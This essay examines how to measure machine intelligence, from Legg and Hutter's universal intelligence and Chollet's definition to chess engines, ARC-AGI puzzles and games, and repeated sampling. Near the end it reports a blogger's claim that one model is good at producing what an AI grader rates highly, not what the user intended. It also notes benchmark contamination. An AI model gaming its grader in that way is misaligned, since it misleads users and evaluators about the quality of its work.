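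The theorem doesn't show that general intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter, replying to a critic who thought it did, point out that it applies only if every problem has equal weight. In practice, some problems are more common than others. For example, safes that click tend to click at the right setting. But the theorem does show that a high average speed-up depends on how well a method suits the chosen mix of problems, so anyone who combines speed-ups has to say which problems count and how much.

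### A positive score without any skill

Averaging can also produce a positive score for a solver that does no better than blind search. Suppose all 1,000 settings of the bicycle lock are equally likely and the thief counts up from 000. The speed-up for each setting is the average number of tries in a random order, 500.5, divided by the thief's number of tries. The log speed-up is 2.7 if the setting is 000 and −0.3 if it is 999. Its average over all settings is 0.13 orders of magnitude, or 0.44 bits.

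Any other fixed order gives the same result. For N candidates with one hidden target, the average is

log10((N + 1)/2) − log10(N!)/N,

which approaches log10(e/2), or about 0.133, as N grows. The score is positive because the logarithm of an average is larger than the average of the logarithms, and this calculation uses the first for the baseline and the second for the thief. If we average the speed-ups without taking logarithms, the thief seems to be 3.7 times as fast as blind search on the bicycle lock and 7.2 times as fast on a lock with a million settings.

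One can easily remove this error by using the average logarithm of the number of tries a random order takes as the baseline, or by comparing the total number of tries over all the problems. Either way, the thief's log speed-up is zero. The error is negligible next to a score of 21, but a system with an uncorrected average of 0.1 over a thousand problems may have no ability at all.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

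Legg and Hutter choose the mix of problems by a mathematical rule. In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns: the agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one example, the environment tosses two coins each round, and the agent wins them if it guesses the number of heads correctly. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

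The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^-K(μ) · V(π, μ).

The sum covers every environment μ that a program can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ. An environment with a complexity of 20 bits gets 1,024 times as much weight as one with a complexity of 30 bits.

They justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, which Smith also used to pick the right continuation of a number sequence. Because simple environments get more weight, agents that expect the simpler pattern score higher on average.

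The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to this measure, because it weights environments unequally. A sorting problem can't dominate the score, because no environment gives a total reward above 1, however many cards there are. Deep Blue scores very low, since chess has a small weight and the program does nothing useful elsewhere. A very basic learner scores higher. It records which action has brought the best reward after each observation, repeats that action 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. It would play chess terribly, but it can exploit simple regularities in a huge number of environments.

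*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the measure favours agents that do well in simple environments. The score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. The figure of 100 is only a rough illustration, because complex environments are so numerous that their tiny weights can add up. But no single complex skill, such as chess or medicine, can change the score much.

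### Why computing cost is missing from the formula

The agent with the highest possible universal intelligence is AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by Hutter that chooses its actions by brute-force search. Before each action, it considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, works through all possible futures and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could carry out this search.

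Legg and Hutter deliberately leave computing resources out of their definition of intelligence. They consider adding resource limits "superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if such limits are an unavoidable part of reality, the definition need not mention them, and that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also argue that we wouldn't call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. They agree that efficiency matters, but as a goal for engineers and not as part of what intelligence means.

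The rat is a good counterexample to MIRI's working definition, which would rank it above the human. The argument that resource limits are superfluous is weaker. A slow thinker misses opportunities in real life, so its limits affect its results, but in the formula the environment waits as long as necessary for the agent's next action, so slow thinking has no effect on the agent's results.

Trial and error in the environment does lower an agent's score if the reward shrinks with each wasted action. Universal intelligence therefore measures how efficiently an agent uses its experience, but not how much it computes. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments that similarly scores a system by comparing the number of actions it takes with the number people need.

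A look-up table can also score well. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that, when later rewards count for less, a table of AIXI's first k actions can get arbitrarily close to the top score if k is large enough. If each reward counts for 5% less than the one before, 90 memorised steps are enough to get within 0.01 of the top. With two possible observations per step, the table needs about 10^27 entries. Legg and Hutter accept this consequence, saying they do not care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, provided it succeeds in a wide range of environments.

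### The choice of universal computer

The weights 2^-K(μ) depend on the computer that defines K. In 2007 Legg and Hutter expected switching from one simple computer to another to have only a minor effect on highly intelligent machines. In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike showed that the effect can be large if any computer may be chosen.

Their proof uses an environment in which one first action leads to "heaven", where the reward is always 1, and another leads to "hell", where it is always 0. One can design a universal computer that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight and divides the remaining 0.1% among all environments in the usual way. An agent whose first action leads to heaven then scores above 0.999, and one that goes to hell scores below 0.001, however either would perform in other environments. AIXI therefore scores near the bottom of the scale if its first action leads to hell.

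Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable behaviour, including doing nothing, there is a universal computer on which it scores close to the maximum. If agents have a finite lifetime, there is a computer on which all agents get the same score.

The choice of computer matters much less for prediction with the universal prior than it does for an agent that acts. A different computer changes the number of prediction errors by at most a constant, and the predictor recovers as more data arrive. An agent can't always recover, because a wrong first action may be irreversible. Even without such traps, an agent that starts with a strong belief that an action leads to hell may never try it, and so never learn that the belief is wrong.

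The computers in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call two of them unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural computer. Markus Müller tried to define natural computers as those that other computers can simulate with short programs, but found that his calculation has no stable solution. Requiring short translations to and from a standard computer moves the problem to the choice of standard. Translations can also be short for contrived computers. An ordinary program needs only about ten extra bits to run on the computer that gives heaven and hell 99.9% of the weight.

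MIRI suggests a less neutral solution in a footnote. A precise definition could give more weight to the goals and environments that people care about, such as doing science in our solar system, than to others, such as acting inside a black hole. This would rule out the contrived cases, but someone would have to choose the weights.

### Difficulty as the cost of a universal search

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) tried to turn Legg and Hutter's definition into a practical test. They give complex environments more weight and take time into account. They also require environments to react immediately and to distinguish between good and bad agents. One version adapts to the agent's level, so a weak agent soon gets easier environments and a strong one gets harder ones.

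José Hernández-Orallo later used the cost of a blind search to grade the task instead of the solver. In *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, the difficulty of a task is the smallest value of

length of a policy in bits + log2(the steps it takes)

over all acceptable policies, where a policy is a program that performs the task. This is Levin's Kt applied to tasks, and it is roughly the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps Levin search needs to find an acceptable policy.

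The sum has to include running time because the shortest policy is often brute force. For sudoku, for example, the shortest program is an exhaustive search, while the program with the lowest sum is an efficient solver.

As a problem gets larger, its difficulty grows far more slowly than the log speed-up. Suppose the policy with the lowest sum for sorting cards is a 200-bit version of insertion sort. Going from 23 cards to 1,000 then raises the difficulty from 208 bits to 219, and the log speed-up over random shuffling from 71 bits to about 8,500.

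The definition requires a pass mark. For example, how hard Pac-Man is depends on how many points count as passing. The definition also applies to tasks, not single questions. Biologists have tested dolphins and sea lions by showing them two panels of dots and rewarding them for choosing the one with fewer. The answer to each question is one bit, left or right, so an animal that always saw the same two panels could memorise the answer. Similarly, 6/3 and 1252/626 both equal 2, and the second is harder only for someone who must also be able to do other divisions.

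The score doesn't depend on how much computation the agent uses, except that the agent has to act within a time limit. A fast computer that uses brute force therefore gets full credit for every task it finishes in time.

### Capability and generality as two numbers

A scale of difficulty makes it possible to see how an agent's successes are distributed. Hernández-Orallo compares two agents that both average 0.8 on five tasks. The first scores between 0.75 and 0.85 on each, while the second has a perfect score on four and zero on the fifth. The first seems more general, but an average can't show this. The variance could if all the tasks were equally hard. When they are not, even a very general agent's scores will vary, because it will do well on the easy tasks and badly on the hard ones.

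He therefore plots ψ(h), the share of tasks of difficulty h that the agent can do, and calculates two numbers from the curve. Capability ψ is the area under the curve. Generality is

1 / √(2m − ψ²),

where m is the area under h · ψ(h). For a given capability, generality is highest if the agent can do every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it.

Suppose one agent can do all tasks up to difficulty 10 and none that are harder. Its capability is 10, m is 50, and its generality is infinite. Another agent can do half of the tasks at every difficulty up to 20. Its capability is also 10, but m is 100 and its generality is 0.1. A specialist that can do one task in a hundred at every difficulty up to 200 has a capability of 2 and a generality of 0.05.

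Neither capability nor generality is enough on its own. An agent that can do every task up to difficulty 1 and none above it has infinite generality, although its capability is only 1. Hernández-Orallo's approach therefore gives up the third premise, that one number is enough, but it prevents a narrow skill on a huge problem from counting as broad competence.

The measure still depends on the choice of universal computer and pass marks, which affect how difficult each task is. Stretching the difficulty scale, for example by taking logarithms, changes both numbers. The share of tasks an agent can do at a given difficulty also depends on which tasks are in the pool. If half of them are variants of sorting, a sorting program will look general. A program with a separate routine for every easy task in the pool would also count as general, even if it could not learn anything new.

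### Chollet's correction for priors and experience

Chollet's definition of 2019 addresses the program with many routines. It identifies intelligence with how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and treats the skills themselves as a product of intelligence. Each task contributes roughly

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

The score is the average over a chosen range of tasks, taking into account the different courses of training a system might go through. Value is how much the people who set the test care about the task. The last three terms are measured relative to the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough:

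- Priors are the part of this program that the system already contains before training.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during training, added up step by step.
- Generalisation difficulty is the part that is still missing if one has both the untrained system and the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly.

Suppose the shortest good program has 1,000 bits. A system starts with 200 of them and receives 300 more in training, so priors plus experience equal 500/1,000, or 0.5. If the untrained system and the shortest program for the training examples together leave 400 bits unexplained, the generalisation difficulty is 0.4, and the ratio of difficulty to priors plus experience is 0.8. A slower learner that needs 600 bits of experience to reach the same skill, with everything else equal, has a ratio of 0.5.

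Under Chollet's definition, a program with insertion sort in its code gets no credit for sorting, because the code already contains the whole solution and the generalisation difficulty is zero. The same is true of a program with a hundred such routines. A system that memorises a table of training examples also gets no credit if the test consists of the same examples. The definition gives the intuitive result in these cases, which cause the most trouble for the fourth premise.

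Chollet's definition measures how efficiently a learner uses information, not computation. If two learners reach the same skill from the same priors and examples, they get the same score, even if one tests 10^18 programs and the other tests ten. Chollet notes that the formula could also account for computation, time and energy, but he doesn't include them. His definition, like Legg and Hutter's, can therefore give brute-force search a high score, as long as the search takes place inside the machine and doesn't require extra examples.

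The definition also requires someone to choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts. Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible agents and recommends using tasks that matter to people. He argues that human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. People would look much less capable on a scale that weighted these two tasks equally than on one made up of everyday tasks.

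Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable, so nobody can calculate the three terms exactly. In practice, Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar priors and stating those priors. The priors he proposes are the knowledge people seem to be born with about objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and basic geometry. His test, ARC, consists of puzzles meant to require only this knowledge. Neither the system nor its developers should have seen the test puzzles before.

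## What game-playing and puzzle-solving AI systems show about the measure

ARC puts Chollet's definition into practice, and the people who run it also record the cost of each answer. Chess programmers have similar, older figures because they can count the positions their programs examine.

### Chess programs

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so there are roughly 35^12, or 3.4 × 10^18, ways to play the next twelve half-moves (six by each player). Deep Blue examined 100 to 200 million positions a second. Even at the higher speed, it would have needed more than 500 years to examine them all. It looked about that far ahead in three minutes, mainly thanks to alpha–beta pruning, which drops a move as soon as one reply makes it worse than an alternative already examined. If the best moves are examined first, the search needs only about 2 × 35^6, or 3.7 billion, positions, which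 takes 18 seconds at the higher speed.

Pruning takes only a few lines of code, yet it can be faster than brute-force search by a factor of up to 9 × 10^8, or 30 bits. This is a true speed-up because pruning leads to a move exactly as good as the one full enumeration would choose.

Later programs examined far fewer positions. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and in 2018 Silver, Hubert and colleagues described its 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading conventional program. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a network to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. It plays the move with the highest estimate without searching further ahead.

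| System | Positions examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | 100–200 million a second | Beat Kasparov |
| Stockfish (2018 match) | 60 million a second | Lost to AlphaZero |
| AlphaZero (2018) | 60,000 a second | 155 wins, 6 losses, 839 draws against Stockfish |
| Network without search (2024) | About 35 a move | Grandmaster-level rating against people in fast online games |

AlphaZero beat Stockfish while searching a thousandth as many positions, but it used much more computation on each one. Its four special-purpose chips could do up to 6 billion operations per position, whereas Stockfish used roughly 2,000 processor cycles. AlphaZero therefore probably did more arithmetic in total than Stockfish.

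The network without search also depends on a lot of earlier search. Its training data contained about 15 billion move evaluations by Stockfish, at 50 milliseconds each, which adds up to 24 years of computer time. Although the network needs far less computation than search to choose each move, it has to play a great many games before its total computation, including this preparation, is lower.

Like insertion sort, these programs save a lot of search without being generally intelligent. They do not rule out a generally intelligent system that also saves a lot of search. AlphaZero's learning method worked for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but each game needed its own trained network, and the chess network could not play Go.

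### ARC puzzles and the price of an answer

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. With ten colours, there are 10^100 ways to fill in a ten-by-ten answer grid.

The winner of the first ARC contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, it used brute-force search over programs built from a library of hand-written operations. A library of 100 operations, such as mirroring a grid or changing a colour, would give 100 million chains of four operations, and a computer can test each chain on the example pairs. That search space is 92 orders of magnitude smaller than the space of possible grids, and the person who chose the operations deserves most of the credit for the reduction. The result shows that short chains of well-chosen operations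 could solve about a fifth of the puzzles, but it isn't evidence that the program was good at finding other kinds of rules.

ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, plots each system's score against its cost per task, and its *Leaderboard* calls the relationship between the two a key measure of efficiency. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning system in the 2025 contest scored 24% on a harder set called ARC-AGI-2, at $0.20 per task. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program search without neural networks that scored 13.33% on the public puzzles for $0.000035 per task.

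Dividing score by cost gives the contest winner 120 percentage points per dollar and the cheap program 381,000, even though the cheap program solved a smaller share of the puzzles. (The comparison is rough because one score comes from hidden puzzles and the other from public ones.) Plotting score and cost on separate axes shows that the cheap program costs much less and the contest winner is more capable, without the need to decide how many dollars a percentage point is worth.

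*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026 the contest winner's score had risen to 91.25% and four teams had passed 85%. At least one strong entry still used program search. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several copies of a language model write candidate programs and test them separately, and another step then revises the answers. It scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, using four graphics processors for twelve hours. The test on the example pairs works much as it did in 2020, but a trained model now proposes the programs, so the system doesn't have to enumerate them.

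A high score on these puzzles doesn't require wide competence. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. Large models may also have had more practice than the test was designed for. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number in the grids, although the prompt never gave the colours. The foundation concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. It also suspects that some developers, deliberately or not, trained models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. Applying Chollet's definition would mean subtracting that experience, but an outsider can't measure it.

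### Counting moves against people

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by making moves. For each completed level, the score is

(moves a person needs / moves the system needs)²,

where the ratio can't exceed 1.15. A system that uses twice as many moves as a person gets 25% for the level, and one that uses ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count more than earlier ones. To save money, the official test stops a system after five times the human number of moves, when it could have earned only 4%. Blind search therefore scores close to zero.

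Ten members of the public try each game. The human baseline for a level is the median result among those who completed it, for example the third-best of five. The foundation chose this baseline to measure how far AI is from learning new skills as efficiently as people do. A speed-up over chance, however large, would not measure that.

The foundation does use chance when it designs the games. Random play should win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, although first levels can be easier. In a game called ls20, random play wins the first level once in 355 tries. Measured against chance, winning that level on the first try would earn 8.5 bits, and winning a level at the 1-in-10,000 limit on the first try would earn 13.3, even if people found the two equally easy. Using a human baseline removes this difference. The cap on the ratio also keeps one lucky shortcut from dominating the average,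 as sorting 1,000 cards could in a test scored by log speed-up. But a measure with a human baseline lacks the neutrality between species that Chis-Ciure and Levin wanted, and it can't be applied to a problem that no person has solved.

Scores rose very quickly in 2026. The table shows results on hidden games. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. An adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next.

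| Model | Date | Standard setup | With adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The figure for Claude Fable 5.2 is Faisal's, from the December results. ARC Prize also lists 97.72% for the same model and 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon, apparently with adapters.

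The setup can matter more than how much a model thinks. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its adjustable reasoning was switched off. That is 34 points higher than its score in the standard setup at maximum reasoning. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported large gains for GPT-5.6 from retaining its reasoning and condensing long histories. A score therefore measures a model together with its memory and software. The standard setup lets us compare models under the same conditions, but a low score in it may partly reflect forgetting.

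Software written for particular games can produce even larger score increases. With one such package, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game, but on another game it scored 0% with or without the package. The second result suggests that much of the skill came from the people who wrote the package. ARC Prize keeps such entries off its official leaderboard for this reason.

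A perfect score can hide further improvement, because a system gets one by needing no more moves than a person. The Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra used 64.1% fewer moves than the human baseline on the 25 public games, which makes it about 2.8 times as efficient, a log speed-up of 1.5 bits. The public games are easier than the hidden ones, and ARC Prize doesn't accept scores on them as evidence of progress towards general intelligence.

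Like Chollet's definition, these scores leave out computation, so a system can learn the rules in a few moves and then search a simulation of the game exhaustively without losing any points. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe software that has a model write a game's rules as a program, test them against what has happened in the game so far, and use the program to plan. That is a good way to learn a game, but the number of moves doesn't show whether the system planned cleverly or searched exhaustively.

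Counting money instead of moves can reverse the ranking of an AI system and people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. The designers aimed for games that people can finish in about 20 minutes, which would cost $10 at $30 an hour. More reasoning doesn't always cost more. In the standard setup, Astra's run at maximum reasoning cost $26,098, compared with $48,090 at medium, because the maximum-reasoning run finished the games in fewer moves.

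Another test of efficient exploration limits how many questions a model can ask. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave models 10 or 20 chances to choose an input to a hidden rule and see its output, then asked them to predict new outputs. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, got more than 70% right on most of the easy rules and about 40% on most of the hard ones. Yin and colleagues blame poor planning of the questions for the errors. The later results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that newer models explore much better, at least in games.

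These results support the claim that the best systems can learn unfamiliar small games in as few moves as people. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls such success impressive but denies that it proves general intelligence. He expects such systems to perform best where answers are easy to verify and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

### Trying many times

If answers are easy to verify, a system can also improve its results by trying again. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each independent try has a 1 − (1 − p)^k probability of succeeding at least once in k tries. With p = 1%, this probability is 63% for 100 tries and 92% for 250.

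Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested this on real software bugs in *Large Language Monkeys*, using automatic tests as the verifier. One open model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one try each and 56% with 250. If every bug had been equally hard for the model, five tries each would have fixed 58%. But some bugs were easy for it and others nearly impossible, so most of the extra tries went to bugs it almost never fixed. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain the slow gains in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. On any one problem, the chance that every try fails falls exponentially with the number of tries, but the average of that chance over many problems falls more slowly because of the hardest ones.

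Counting tries also helps show what training has changed. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The trained models did better on the first try, but with hundreds of tries the original models caught up or solved more problems. In those experiments, training seems to have shortened the search for answers the models could already find, without enabling them to find new ones. If the chance of success on one try rises from 1% to 50%, the expected number of tries falls from 100 to 2, a speed-up of 50. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) found that much longer training let a model solve problems it had previously failed however often it tried, so the limit doesn't always hold.

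Success after many tries can also come from luck. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so there are only 1,000 possibilities. A thousand random guesses have a 63% chance of including the correct answer. A high success rate after a thousand tries therefore means little on such a test unless somebody compares it with random guessing or reads the reasoning.

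Researchers still use repeated sampling with much stronger models. Zeng and colleagues ran every public ARC-AGI-3 game with one model, reran those with scores below 80 using a stronger one, and kept the higher score for each game. Their 99% therefore measures performance with access to the scores and a second attempt at low-scoring games, neither of which is available to a player who has to succeed on first contact with a game.

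### The Survival Game

Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*, turn the number of tries into a definition of intelligence. In their "Survival Game", a system keeps proposing answers until one is right, and fewer failures mean higher intelligence. They distinguish three levels by how the number of failures varies across a task:

- At the Limited level, the average number of failures is infinite.
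- At the Capable level, the average is finite but the variance is infinite.
- At the Autonomous level, both are finite.

The difference depends on the hardest problems. Suppose the share of problems that need more than k tries falls in proportion to k^-α. The average number of tries is finite only if α is above 1, and the variance is finite only if α is above 2. With α = 0.5, a system has to quadruple its tries to halve the share of unsolved problems. With α = 3, doubling the tries cuts that share to an eighth. The rule favors reliable systems, and an average over the easier problems can hide how reliable a system is.

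However, the average number of failures can be infinite only if there is an endless supply of ever harder problems. A thief who counts up from 000 on a bicycle lock fails at most 999 times, so the average and the variance are finite. Taken literally, the definition therefore puts brute-force search at the highest level on every problem with a finite list of candidates, even though its speed-up over brute force is 1. In practice, Zhan and colleagues have to judge from a limited number of failures how the curve would continue.

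"Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error" found that AI systems reached the Autonomous level on simple tasks but were far from it in vision, search, recommendation and language. Extending the trend in model size, it projected that general language tasks would require 10^26 parameters, and estimated that this would take about 70 years of hardware progress. The projection assumes that models will keep improving mainly by getting larger. Size is clearly not the only way to improve results, since GPT-6 Astra went from 62.7% to 99.9% when the same model was given a different setup. That increase doesn't show that Astra has reached the Autonomous level, because nobody seems to have published its failure counts on a comparable range of tasks.

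### Work that is hard to check

Chess, ARC and software tests all provide a clear sign of success, but much other work doesn't. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the reasoning models of early 2026 could automate work in any field where they had enough knowledge and got exact feedback on their answers. Without such feedback, a high score on games and puzzles is a weaker guide to a model's usefulness.

In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra matches Claude Fable 5.2 on an index of capabilities from the research group Epoch AI, but reports that most feedback on Astra has been negative. He finds that it solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't state the goal either, but a level ends when the player reaches it, while a vague request has no such signal.

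The way a test is graded can also affect which model scores higher. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks, and reports large gains over Claude Opus 5.5 on some benchmarks. But Opus 5.5 still leads on two benchmarks where a judge evaluates the finished work. These are one reviewer's impressions and a few benchmark results, so they don't show that either model searches inefficiently.

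Without a reliable verifier, more attempts help only if someone can pick out the best one. Mowshowitz thinks Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. If Astra wrote a hundred reports and another model chose among them, the chosen report might score well with that model but be less useful to the reader.
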